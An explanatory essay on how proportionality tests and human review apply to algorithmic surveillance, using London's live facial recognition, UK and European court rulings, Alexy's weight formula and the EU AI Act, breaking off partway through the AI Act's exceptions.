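# Proportionality and human review in algorithmic surveillance

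## How an algorithmic surveillance decision is made

Algorithmic surveillance is monitoring in which software selects, matches or scores people for official attention. Police forces use it to find suspects in a crowd, border agencies to pick out travellers for questioning, and intelligence agencies to search more communications records than analysts could read. The output goes to an official, who stops a person, refuses a visa, adds a name to a list, or does nothing.

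Two safeguards, proportionality and human review, are supposed to keep algorithmic surveillance in check. Proportionality means that a state may interfere with people's rights only as far as its aim justifies. It mostly governs whether officials switch a system on and how widely they use it. Human review means that each time the system picks somebody out, a person examines the software's output before anyone acts on it.

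Both safeguards belong to a longer sequence of six steps:

1. Authorisation: a judge, an independent body or a senior officer approves the measure before it begins.
2. Collection: a camera or a database gathers the data.
3. Scoring: software compares or rates what came in.
4. Alert: the software signals that a person or record matches what it was told to look for.
5. Human review: someone examines the alert.
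6. Action and later audit: officials act, and other people can afterwards inspect the record of what they did.

### Three kinds of system

Identity matching checks whether a person is already on a list. Under the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy*, for example, British immigration enforcement officers scan faces at selected ports to find people who return in breach of a deportation order. Risk scoring rates people by how closely they fit a pattern that officials regard as suspicious. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) reports that French travel authorities have done this since 2016, using software from the company Idemia that flags airline passengers based on their routes and how they paid. Other systems pick out unusual records without starting from a named person. A 2015 French law lets the state run algorithms over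 large sets of metadata (data about communications, such as who contacted whom and when) to look for possible terrorist activity.

A reviewer can usually check an identity match against a passport, because the match is a claim about a present fact. A risk score is closer to a forecast, and there may be nothing to compare it with at the time of review. An analyst can often find out whether an unusual record has an innocent explanation, but only by looking further into someone's life.

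Outsiders can see very little of how these decisions are made. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study by the campaign group Privacy International based on leaks, procurement notices and public statements, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to map relationships and identify targets, almost entirely in secret. Police facial recognition in London is far more open, with a published policy and log. It is therefore the best worked example, though it probably makes algorithmic surveillance look better than it generally is.

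### The six steps in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The camera is mounted on a police van or a lamppost, with officers and warning signs nearby, according to the UK government's *Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2025). Police also use the technology in two other ways. In retrospective searching, an officer runs an existing image, such as one from a shop's CCTV, against a database. In a newer variant, an officer photographs someone with a phone app and searches at once. The College of Policing's guidance for officers, *Live facial recognition*, treats both as fundamentally different from live use because a person has already decided that a particular face is worth submitting. Live software processes everyone who walks past, without anyone selecting them first.

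London's Metropolitan Police began using live facial recognition in 2016 and made it fully operational in January 2020. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed a challenge to the system and described it in detail. The rules they described date from September 2024 and were under annual review by the force in early 2026.

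An officer who wants a camera deployment applies in writing to an Authorising Officer. The deployment must support policing of a crime hotspot, protect an event or a piece of critical national infrastructure, or follow up specific intelligence that a listed person is likely to be at a particular place. A hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for that police district. To find hotspots, the force divides the map of London into a fixed grid of hexagons and scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they did and the number of days on which they happened. This scoring helps to choose hotspot locations before any camera arrives. The Authorising Officer must refuse any deployment they do not judge proportionate.

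Who is on the watchlist depends on its use. For a crime hotspot, it can include people whom the local command suspects of the kinds of offence common there, people suspected of serious crime anywhere, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders. If there is specific intelligence about a location, officers may also add missing people, vulnerable people and victims of serious crime, so not everyone on the list is a suspect. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the lists contained from 13,419 to 19,199 names.

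**Collection.** The camera can capture usable faces only within its "Zone of Recognition", which is generally smaller than its full view. The software finds each face and turns its features into a set of numbers, the biometric template. It does the same to the photographs on the watchlist. In the similar railway system covered by British Transport Police's *LFR Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), the watchlist photographs are normally custody images, which police take of people they have arrested.

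The software compares each passer-by's template with the templates on the watchlist and produces a similarity score for each comparison. The score measures how closely two images resemble each other, so a score of 0.64 does not mean there is a 64 per cent chance that they show the same person.

**Alert.** If the score exceeds a preset threshold, the software raises an alert. The force used a threshold of 0.6 until June 2024, tried 0.62 for about two weeks that July, and has used 0.64 since. When a face raises no alert, the system immediately and automatically deletes its template and blurs the face on the operator's screen. The force keeps the ordinary CCTV footage for up to 31 days and must delete the watchlist within 24 hours.

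**Human review.** Specially trained police called Engagement Officers look at the two images and decide whether the match is "viable" and what to do about it. They have to consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings might have misled the software. An alert must not lead automatically to an approach, but the same paragraph of the policy sets a general expectation that officers will go and speak to the person, subject to their assessment of the match and any risk. Approaching is therefore the default.

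Officers then make a further check in the street, where they can ask for a name, look at documents and consult police records. Under the policy, an alert alone should not be sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, and officers should make more enquiries first. If a person does not comply and an officer honestly believes that force of law is needed at once, the officer may act before making those enquiries but must make them as soon as practicable. The street check provides much better evidence than a comparison of two photographs, but it means stopping the person, as happened to Shaun Thompson, a community worker, when the system matched him with his brother in February 2024.

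**Action and later audit.** Officers arrest the person, deal with them in some other way, or take no action. They keep logs during the deployment, an internal Technology Board oversees the programme, and the force publishes figures for each deployment. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists six hours of scanning on Ilford High Street on 6 January, with a watchlist of 16,843 and an estimated 18,285 faces. Multiplying the last two gives about 308 million comparisons. These produced 12 alerts, all of which the force counts as correct. Seven led to arrests, two to other outcomes and three to no action. An outsider can learn a good deal from these figures, but they don't include how long an officer looked at the images or why the officer thought a match viable.

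### Which decisions are consequential

A consequential decision is one that seriously affects a person, however much of the work the software did. Examples are a stop, an arrest, a visa refusal, a place on a watchlist and, in war, an attack. An alert that an officer looks at and dismisses is not consequential, but adding someone to a watchlist is, even though it happens before the software has scanned anyone and the person may never hear of it.

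Scanning a face and deleting the result almost at once is harder to classify. The scan interferes with the right to private life, and London's Authorising Officers have to assume that it does so for everyone who passes the camera. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), an earlier case about the same technology, the Court of Appeal nonetheless called the impact on a passer-by negligible and declined to multiply it by the number of people scanned. On that view, the scan alone falls well short of a consequential decision. The campaigners who brought the London case put more weight on the numbers, since the overwhelming majority of people scanned are under no suspicion.

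### False alerts and missed targets

The software can raise a false alert by matching a passer-by to somebody else on the watchlist, or it can miss a person on the watchlist who walks past. Raising the threshold for a match score reduces false alerts but makes the software miss more of the people the police want, and lowering it does the reverse. For any given software and camera, someone has to choose how much of one error to accept in order to reduce the other. The two errors harm different people. A false alert affects the innocent person whom officers approach, while a missed target may harm the next victim of a wanted man, or a missing teenager whom nobody finds.

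False alerts also tend to come to light when officers check the person's identity, but missed targets leave almost no trace. In the South Wales case, the police could analyse the people who had triggered alerts, but the identity of everyone else was unknown because the system had deleted their data. The Court of Appeal accepted that this deletion was a safeguard, and also that it prevented the force from using its own deployments to test the software for racial or gender bias. The same difficulty affects the true recognition rate, the usual measure of missed targets. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document*, an earlier edition of its immigration policy, defines this rate in terms of watchlisted people who are known to have passed the camera, and on an ordinary street nobody knows which of them have.

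Human review has the same limitation, because the Engagement Officers see only what the software sends them. They can dismiss false alerts but cannot find a person the software missed.

### Two questions, and why they are linked

One question is whether the state may scan more people, keep more data or lower a threshold when an attack seems imminent, and whether it must undo these changes when the danger passes. The other is whether reviewers check the software's decisions and sometimes reach a different answer, or just sign off on them.

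Judging proportionality means weighing a measure's effects on people against what it achieves, and those effects depend partly on the reviewer. An officer who rejects a false alert at the screen spares an innocent person a stop and possibly an arrest. A court or minister who finds a system proportionate because a human checks its output is therefore assuming that reviewers reject most false alerts, and that part of the finding is unsupported if the check is nominal.

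The South Wales litigation shows how easily judges can assume that human review will catch the software's errors, although the passages concern a different duty, the obligation on public bodies to consider how their policies affect equality. The lower court, the Divisional Court, described the officer's review as "an important failsafe" when it rejected the claim that the police had neglected possible bias in the software. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It said that the equality duty required the force to make its own enquiries, which it had not done, and that people also make mistakes, particularly when they try to identify someone they have never seen before. English judges have to warn juries about this risk.

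The quality of the review, however, makes no difference to most people who pass the camera. Officers reviewed only a dozen of the roughly 18,000 faces scanned in Ilford. The rest depend for protection on the deletion of their data and on limits on where the van may park and whom the police may look for. Even a perfect reviewer would not settle whether seven arrests justify scanning that many people. The scale of surveillance also affects the quality of review. When an authority responds to a threat with a longer watchlist or a lower threshold, officers receive more alerts and, unless someone adds staff, have less time for each.

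## The proportionality test, step by step

The proportionality test is a fixed sequence of four questions about any measure that interferes with a right. Does it pursue a legitimate aim? Can it help to achieve that aim? Would a less intrusive measure work as well? Does the benefit justify the interference? Judges ask these questions after the event, while London's Authorising Officers have to ask similar ones beforehand.

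The test grew out of German police law. The Prussian General Code of 1794 authorized the police to take the measures necessary to keep public order, and by the late nineteenth century Prussian administrative courts were striking down police orders that went further than the danger required. After 1949 the Federal Constitutional Court applied the idea to legislation. In its 1958 Pharmacy judgment, about a Bavarian law restricting new pharmacies, the court required stronger reasons for more severe limits on the freedom to choose an occupation.

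Both European courts then adopted the principle. The EU's Court of Justice did so in 1970. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 allows interference with private life only where it is "necessary in a democratic society". Since the 1970s the court has read those words as requiring proportionality. English judges apply the principle under the Human Rights Act 1998, in the version the Supreme Court settled in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), a case about sanctions on an Iranian bank.

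### A clear basis in law comes first

An interference must be "in accordance with the law" before its proportionality is assessed. The measure needs some basis in domestic law, and the public must be able to find and understand the rules. The rules must also be foreseeable, which, on the test that Holgate and Farbey applied, means that the law itself must set the limits of the power rather than leave them to the official using it.

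Legality and proportionality are separate requirements, since a clear law can authorise something grossly excessive and officers may use a vague power with restraint. In *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010), the Strasbourg court condemned a counter-terrorism power that let officers stop and search people on a hunch, without suspecting them of anything. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court accepted a power to search for knives without individual suspicion, because each authorisation covered a defined area for a limited time and a senior officer had to record the grounds. The police need not warn people that they are listening, but the law must set out the circumstances and conditions in which officials may use secret surveillance. The more intrusive the measure, the more precise the law must be.

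No statute specifically governs police use of facial recognition in Britain. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) describes how forces rely on their internal policies for a legal basis, within the framework of data protection and human rights law. Two court cases have tested whether that is enough.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. According to Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), he won his appeal on three of five grounds. On legality, the Court of Appeal found that the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to send the cameras. One category on the list was "other persons where intelligence is required", and no document contained any criteria for location.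 The judges thought that a local policy could supply the missing rules without new legislation, and that it should state that the system deletes unmatched faces at once.

The Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024 has such rules, and in April 2026 Holgate and Farbey held that they were adequate. The claimants, Shaun Thompson and the campaigner Silkie Carlo, argued that the definition of a crime hotspot let the force deploy almost anywhere. Their expert, Martin Utley, first estimated that hotspots and their access routes covered 85 per cent of London, then 62 per cent when he counted only roads and paths. The force replied that hotspots covered 25 per cent, and that it could physically deploy in only 7.6 per cent. The judges found the dispute irrelevant, because a rule can cover a large area without being arbitrary. They relied on the fact that the purpose of a deployment, the list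 and the location constrained one another, and that an officer had to refuse any disproportionate deployment.

The claimants expressly declined to argue that the system was disproportionate, so the ruling establishes that London's rules are clear but leaves open whether scanning on this scale is justified. The court counted the officers' duty to assess proportionality as a safeguard but, as William Page points out on the law blog Inforrm, never asked whether any particular deployment was proportionate. The judges also accepted that the force may have used the same watchlist in different places, which would be hard to reconcile with a policy of building each list for a specific deployment, but the claimants had not pleaded the point.

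Thompson has said he will seek to appeal. Carlo told Computer Weekly (*UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*) that the aim is to reserve the cameras for the most serious cases. That is a proportionality argument, and an appeal limited to the grounds argued in the High Court would not cover it.

### What an agency has to show at each stage

The aim is the easiest stage, and agencies rarely fail it, because Article 8's permitted reasons include national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. An agency should still give evidence of a particular threat, because the later stages test the tool against the stated aim. If the aim is just "preventing crime", almost any tool helps and no narrower tool helps as much. London's policy guards against this by requiring the officer to name the main types of offence in the hotspot.

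Suitability requires a rational connection between the measure and the aim, and a modest contribution to the aim is enough. Past deployments are the natural evidence. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, analysed 130 London deployments from September 2024 to May 2025. The cameras scanned 1,707,194 faces against lists averaging 15,537 names, and the average deployment identified 0.06 per cent of the list, or about nine people. At least one deployment identified nobody. This record is probably enough to pass the suitability test, but it does not show how many of the nine the police would have found anyway.

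At the necessity stage, the question is whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the aim. An agency ought to compare its measure with the results of milder ones, such as visiting the last known address, using a shorter list, or searching existing CCTV for one suspect. Agencies seldom test such alternatives, and one that would need fifty more officers is easy to dismiss as less effective. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), a report for CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, relays an argument that this stage protects rights better than the final balance does, because comparing measures makes people notice the alternatives. The report's interviews with government, police and independent lawyers also revealed confusion about "necessity", which some people used for whether there is a pressing need at all and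 others for whether something milder would do. An officer who ticks "necessary" on a form may therefore have answered only one of these questions.

The last step is to weigh the rights of the individual against the interests of the community. The agency should show how much it expects to gain, whom the measure affects, how sensitive the place is, and what happens to people the software wrongly flags. In London, the officer must also consider whether the cameras would deter people from worship or protest.

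At all four stages, the agency that wants the power also holds most of the evidence. Janjeva and colleagues cite the legal scholars Fiona de Londras and Jasmin Tregidga, who warn that assessments written before a decision may reinforce the assumptions behind it.

### Alexy's formula, with numbers

Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, tried to make the final balance explicit in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* and later essays. His weight formula, with the letters slightly changed, is:

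W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the right and the bottom line the aim that competes with it. I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and I₂ is how serious the loss to the aim would be if the state did not act. Alexy grades both on a three-point scale: light (1), moderate (2) and serious (4). A is the abstract weight of each principle, which matters when, for example, life competes with property. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side: 1 if certain, ½ if plausible, ¼ if merely not evidently false. If W is above 1 the right prevails, and if it is below 1 the measure does. If W is exactly 1, Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

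Suppose police park a van on a high street and scan 13,000 people, about the London average. One day they are looking for murder suspects, and another day for people with unpaid fines. The London policy covers "those wanted by the courts", which could include someone with a warrant over a fine. If privacy and public safety have equal abstract weight, A₁ and A₂ cancel. The scan certainly takes place, so R₁ is 1. Catching a murderer is a serious aim, worth 4, and collecting a fine is a light one, worth 1.

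How reliably the police can expect the van to help depends on what they know. If they have specific intelligence that a murder suspect will be there, success is plausible (½). If they have a list of suspects from all over the city, success is only "not evidently false" (¼). If they are looking for fine defaulters, it is plausible that a few will walk past (½), because there are many of them.

| Whom the police are looking for | Bottom line (I₂ × R₂) | W if the scan is negligible (¼) | W if light (1) | W if moderate (2) |
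| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murder suspect, specific intelligence | 4 × ½ = 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Murder suspects, no local intelligence | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| People with unpaid fines | 1 × ½ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

If the scan is a light interference, the intelligence-led search for a murderer passes easily and the speculative one ties. The search for fine defaulters fails, and would only tie even if it were certain to succeed. If the scan is a moderate interference, the intelligence-led search for a murderer only ties.

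The "negligible" column is an addition to Alexy's scale, and I₁ is set there, at ¼, because the Court of Appeal in Bridges called the impact on a passer-by negligible. With that value, all three searches pass, including the one for unpaid fines. The result therefore depends mostly on the labels chosen for how bad the scan is and how much the aim matters, and the police can't prove either label with data. Reliability is the only input their records could settle. A real court would probably stop the fines search at the necessity stage anyway, since the authorities can usually write to a defaulter at home.

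Real deployments mix the two kinds of target. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a Monday when cameras at Victoria and Tottenham led to six arrests, including for threats to kill and breaching a court order. Holgate and Farbey reasoned that once a list can locate some people, adding others causes no more intrusion for innocent passers-by. If so, police who can justify scanning for a murderer can add fine defaulters to the list without having to justify any further intrusion on passers-by.

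The length of a watchlist seems to matter to proportionality, because a longer list makes false matches more likely. In tests on the Metropolitan Police's software at a threshold of 0.6, the National Physical Laboratory found one false match per 60,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,000 names, and one per 6,000 with a list of 10,000. The force has since raised its threshold, so current rates are probably lower, but every added name still brings some extra risk to strangers. The person added also has rights, as the force's policy acknowledges. An agency should therefore have to justify each category of names separately.

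### Does it matter how many people the cameras scan?

The calculation above would give the same result for 13 people or 13 million as for 13,000, unless somebody decided that scale made the interference more serious. The Court of Appeal refused to treat scale that way in Bridges, because a very slight impact "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected". It agreed with the lower court that the use was proportionate. Panopticon's *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal* adds that the judges gave weight to the force's efforts to publicise the cameras.

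This argument has some merit. If trivial harms add up, enough mild annoyance will outweigh a life, which few people accept. A police lawyer whom Janjeva and colleagues interviewed made the same point about collateral intrusion and the right to life. Bridges was also suing over interference with his own rights on two particular occasions.

But courts do add up the benefits. The fourth stage weighs the interference with one individual's rights against the interests of the whole community. If the police send out ten vans instead of one, they can expect about ten times the arrests, while the interference with any one passer-by's rights stays negligible. The balance then shifts further in favour of the police as they scan more people, so the test can never limit how many they scan. The campaign group Big Brother Watch puts the number of faces scanned in London in 2025 at 4.2 million, but on the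 Bridges reasoning that total doesn't affect whether the scanning is proportionate.

Some harms are also greater than the sum of many small ones. Carlo had planned to join a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation, but stayed away after the police announced they would use the cameras. If a thousand people make that choice, the demonstration is smaller, and those who do attend lose something too. According to Reuters, the Metropolitan Police first used live facial recognition at a protest in May 2026, on the approaches to an anti-immigration march. The force cited intelligence that someone attending might threaten public safety.

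Someone who lives near the permanent cameras in Croydon may pass them every day, and nothing in Bridges forbids counting these repeated scans of the same person. In the Thompson case, the judges refused to consider permanent cameras because they said it would be speculation.

Other rules do take account of how many people are affected. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs most digital surveillance in Britain, has special rules for bulk personal datasets because most people in them are of no interest to the agencies. Under London's own policy, the more people a deployment affects, the less likely it is to be proportionate. Holgate and Farbey cited that clause in answer to concerns about "sheer numbers", but in the same judgment they repeated that the impact is not a matter of multiplication. These positions are consistent only if the Bridges reasoning limits what one passer-by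 can claim in court but does not determine how many vans the police should send. The reasoning is defensible on that reading, but it leaves the question of scale to the force, and no court has yet reviewed the force's decision.

### How automated analysis changes the intrusion

The Court of Appeal placed live facial recognition somewhere between keeping photographs and keeping fingerprints or DNA, because the software automatically processes sensitive data about large numbers of people of no interest to the police. It was not persuaded that using the software is the same as posting officers to watch a crowd. UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* argues that nobody would object if a force posted scores of officers with perfect memories at a public event to look for 800 wanted people, and that a computer doing the same job more cheaply is no worse. But the lower cost also matters, because a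 force that had to pay for the officers would post them rarely, and the software removes that limit.

The people Janjeva and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether selection by machine invades privacy less. A government lawyer thought it does, because at first no human is aware of the material. Others were less sure, and a police lawyer called it only "perhaps" less intrusive, provided that a human would be allowed to do the same job. Janjeva and colleagues also quote an argument from earlier research that the intrusion lies in collecting, storing and processing the data, whether a person or a machine does it. Machine learning adds intrusions of its own. Developers need training data, often about people who are under no suspicion, and may keep it longer than operational data. The results are probabilities, so some will point to the wrong person. Software can also combine records that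 reveal little individually, such as who phoned whom, into something as revealing as the conversations.

CETaS's framework for assessing all this is a list of questions under six headings:

- Datasets: how sensitive are they, and could the volume be smaller?
- Results: how accurate are they, and do they feed straight into another automated system?
- Human inspection: at what point does a person look, and can staff cope with the amount?
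- Tool design: what biases does the method have, and who can change its thresholds?
- Data management: who has access, and when does the agency delete the data?
- Timelines and resources: how urgent is the threat, and how grave?

Janjeva and colleagues intend the answers to show where a proposal is risky, so that it gets closer scrutiny. The answers do not determine whether the proposal is proportionate. Several questions concern how one factor affects another. For example, an uncertain algorithm usually sends more material to human reviewers, and an urgent threat lowers the accuracy that an agency will demand, because analysts fear missing an attack more than raising a false alarm. One question is whether intrusion stays constant, adds up or multiplies as a system moves from monitoring individuals to monitoring populations, the issue settled in Bridges. The interviewees hardly mentioned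 this question.

The framework is limited to analysing data that an agency already holds, so it cannot settle whether to collect the data. Janjeva and colleagues developed it with input from 14 participants, few of them from outside government and policing. They recommended that agencies try it out and assess whether it helps, so in 2023 it was still an untested proposal.

### Two objections

Stavros Tsakyrakis, in "Proportionality: An assault on human rights?" (2009), and Grégoire Webber, in *The Negotiable Constitution* (2009), attacked the idea of balancing itself. They argued that there is no common unit for a passer-by's privacy and a wanted man's arrest, so saying that one outweighs the other presents a choice as a measurement. Tsakyrakis added that balancing lets judges avoid the moral argument about what a right is for.

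Alexy replies that judges need only rank the two sides, and can give reasons for the ranking. Most people would agree that a health warning on a cigarette packet is a light burden on the manufacturer, and that the danger of smoking is serious. Janjeva and colleagues likewise note that the values need not be precise. Ranking works well at the extremes but much less well in the middle. Moving the scan from light to moderate changed the result of two of the three searches in the table, and the formula doesn't help anyone choose between those words. It is mainly useful for making people say which input, from I₁ to R₂, they disagree about. Some evidence also suggests that the choice of ranking follows prior opinion. Janjeva and colleagues cite an experiment by Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mordechai Kremnitzer and Sharon Alon (2016), in which legal experts' policy preferences appeared to influence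 whether they judged an action proportionate.

Critics also complain that courts defer to the state whenever it invokes security. Judges often can't assess the intelligence, and they won't be held responsible for an attack. In Alexy's terms, a court that takes the agency's word for the threat lets one party set the value of R₂. In June 2026 five appeal judges restored the government's ban on the protest group Palestine Action. They held that the lower court had erred in its approach to the fair balance between the ban and free expression (Metzer 2026, *Court of Appeal upholds Palestine Action proscription*).

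But deference has limits. In 2004 the House of Lords accepted the government's view that terrorism threatened the life of the nation, but still ruled against the detention of foreign suspects without trial, partly because British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free. In *Bank Mellat* the majority found the sanctions disproportionate. Lord Reed, whose formulation of the four stages English courts now use, dissented. Judges can reasonably trust an agency on facts that it knows better, but they have less reason to trust it on how much privacy is worth. One way to reduce the room for deference is to fix in advance which threats can justify which measures, as the EU's Court of Justice has done with its scale of threats.

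American courts instead start by deciding whether there was a search at all, because the Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". That usually depends on whether the state invaded an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If there was no search, the amendment requires no justification. Police normally need a warrant for a search, but where an exception applies, judges weigh the intrusion against the government's interest. The Supreme Court has refused to insist on the least intrusive means. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), it struck down road checkpoints whose main purpose was to find drugs, while suggesting that police might set one up to catch a dangerous criminal fleeing by a particular route. That distinction is close to the one between a hotspot deployment and a search for one murderer. However, the Court has not decided whether scanning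 faces in a public street is a search, and if it is not, courts would never reach that distinction.

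## How law ties surveillance powers to the level of threat

The EU's Court of Justice does part of the balancing in advance by ranking the reasons a state can give for surveillance and ranking measures by how much they reveal about people. It allows the most revealing measures only for the most serious reasons. These rulings concern the metadata that phone and internet companies hold, which lawyers call traffic and location data. EU legislators have since applied a similar idea to facial recognition.

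### The EU court's scale

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, challenged its government's rules on keeping these records. In the case that bears its name, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2020) held that EU law forbids bulk collection as a routine precaution. Bulk collection, which the judges called "general and indiscriminate", means gathering data on a whole population or service without prior suspicion of the individuals. According to the legal journal eucrim, the court objected that nothing links the conduct of the people whose records the companies keep to the aim of the law. Most customers have done nothing to attract attention, yet a year of their records would show where they live, where they go and whom they know.

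The judges then listed exceptions, which they refined in 2022 and 2024. Together these make up a scale:

| What the state faces | What it may order | For how long | Who reviews the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious threat to national security, "genuine and present or foreseeable" | Companies keep everyone's traffic and location data | As long as strictly necessary; renewable if the threat persists | A court or independent body with binding powers |
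| The same | Software analyses everyone's traffic and location data | A strictly limited period | A court or independent body with binding powers |
| Valid reason to suspect someone of involvement in terrorism | Real-time collection of that person's traffic and location data | As long as strictly necessary | A court or independent body, beforehand unless urgent |
| Serious crime or a serious threat to public security | Companies keep traffic and location data for chosen groups or areas | As long as strictly necessary; renewable | No particular body; national law must set safeguards |
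| Serious crime | "Quick freeze": companies preserve records they already hold | A specified period | A court, if someone challenges the order |
| Serious crime or a serious threat to public security | Companies keep everyone's IP addresses | As long as strictly necessary | No particular body; national law must set safeguards |
| Any crime | Companies keep everyone's IP addresses, strictly apart from other data | As long as strictly necessary | A court or independent body, before the police link data in a revealing way |
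| Any crime | Companies keep the identity of their customers | No fixed limit | No particular body |

The table shows what companies may have to keep. If the police want to look at someone's traffic and location data in a criminal case, a court or independent body normally has to approve the request first.

Running software over everyone's records ranks at the top of the scale, alongside keeping those records. France had defended its 2015 algorithms partly by arguing that they identify nobody until they find something. The judges still considered the analysis a particularly serious interference because it covers everyone who uses the network. They required a person to re-examine each result before the state acted against anyone. A June 2022 ruling on air passenger data applied the same threat test to flights within the EU.

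None of the time limits sets a fixed period. "Strictly necessary" could mean ten weeks or a year, and a government that wants a year can usually find a reason for it.

### What counts as "genuine and present or foreseeable"

A state that wants its companies to keep everyone's records must show that the threat meets three conditions. It must concern national security, which the court defined as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. It must be genuine, meaning that the government has evidence of it. And it must be present or foreseeable. As Prabu and Wisniak note, the court explained in *SpaceNet and Telekom Deutschland* (2022) that this presupposes that "sufficiently concrete circumstances have arisen", so a standing possibility that something terrible could happen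 is not enough.

The 2022 case *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* arose from the murder of Elaine O'Hara, who disappeared in Ireland in 2012. Detectives used phone location records, which Irish companies had to keep for two years, to connect Graham Dwyer with phones used to contact her, and a jury convicted him in 2015. The European Commission suggested that the EU's Court of Justice could treat particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. The judges refused, reasoning that murder is a general and permanent risk in any society, so bulk retention justified by it would never end. They also refused to let police investigating serious crime use records that companies had kept because of a national security threat, since that would make it pointless to rank national security above serious crime.

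This did not help Dwyer. EU law leaves the admissibility of evidence to national courts, and the Irish Supreme Court dismissed his appeal in 2024.

In SpaceNet, Germany defended a much milder law. It required companies to keep traffic data for only ten weeks and location data for four, and it excluded the websites people visited and their emails. The court still found it unlawful, because even four weeks of someone's movements reveals a great deal and no sufficiently concrete threat justified the law. Because the court rejected even a moderate law, the ruling is probably the best evidence that it enforces the link between surveillance powers and the level of threat.

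"Foreseeable" is much less demanding. The judges set no minimum probability or time horizon, so a government can call an attack foreseeable when its intelligence service expects one at some point, even if it can't say where.

### How the scale bent for IP addresses

In 2020 the court allowed states to make companies keep everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, but only to fight serious crime or serious threats. In April 2024, in a second case named after La Quadrature du Net, it relaxed this limit for an agency that pursues illegal downloading.

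Copyright holders send the French regulator, now called Arcom, the IP addresses of people sharing films or music, and Arcom asks internet companies who the subscribers are. It sends a warning by email, then a letter, and after a third incident it can refer the person to a prosecutor, who may seek a fine of up to €1,500. Although this is not serious crime, the judges allowed the system on condition that companies store IP addresses so strictly apart from other data that no one can use them to build a picture of a person's life. The judges also thought that repeatedly linking a subscriber to the titles of downloaded works might reveal something intimate, such as sexual orientation or political views, so a court or independent body must approve the link before the regulator makes it a third time.

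In 2026 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, applied this ruling and found the scheme contrary to EU law (Blocman, 2026, *Graduated response mechanism designed to combat online piracy of protected works*). The decree let Arcom make that third link without outside approval. According to the Conseil d'État's *Protection des droits d'auteur contre le piratage*, until the government revises the decree, Arcom may identify subscribers for minor offences only if companies have stored the data as the EU court requires.

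The 2024 ruling can be read in two ways. The judges may have found a less intrusive form of the measure and lowered the level of threat needed to justify it, which is how a scale should work. Or they may have started from a practice they did not want to stop. They said that without IP addresses, investigators often have no other lead on an offence committed entirely online. Either way, a state can lower the level of threat needed to justify a measure by changing how companies store the data.

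### Strasbourg puts safeguards at every stage instead

The European Court of Human Rights did not adopt the EU ruling's threat test in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), although its judgment summarises that ruling. The case challenged programmes that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, had revealed in 2013. The British agency GCHQ was tapping the cables that carry internet traffic and filtering what passed through. The Court held that a state may routinely run bulk interception to find threats it does not yet know about.

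The state must limit each stage of the process. The judges described four stages, in which the agency intercepts and briefly stores communications, software searches them with "selectors" such as an email address, analysts read the results, and the agency keeps, uses or shares them. The interference with privacy grows at each stage. The agency must therefore assess necessity and proportionality at each one, an independent body must approve the operation at the start, and independent bodies must supervise it and be able to review it afterwards.

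Britain failed on three points. A minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants. The applications did not state the categories of selector that analysts would use. Analysts also needed no prior internal authorisation to use selectors tied to a particular person. A government can fix all three of these procedural faults without intercepting any less.

British law allowed bulk interception for serious crime as well as national security, and the Strasbourg judges accepted that. The EU court refuses to let serious crime justify bulk retention. The difference is partly technical, because EU rules apply when a state orders companies to process data but not when an agency taps a cable itself. When an agency does that, the Strasbourg approach is the main European constraint. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who dissented in part, thought the Strasbourg majority had opened the way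 to an electronic Big Brother in Europe.

The EU court's scale depends on an honest account of the threat, while Strasbourg's safeguards depend on supervisors who can see what analysts do and have the power to object. The Strasbourg safeguards also put no limit on how much the state collects, as long as each stage complies with them.

### What the EU allows police to do with live facial recognition

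The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends the idea of a threat test to cameras. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits police from using "real-time remote biometric identification", which includes live facial recognition, in publicly accessible places. It makes exceptions for three purposes:

- a targeted search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
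- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding someone suspected or convicted of one of sixteen kinds of serious offence, such as murder, rape, armed robbery or drug trafficking, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

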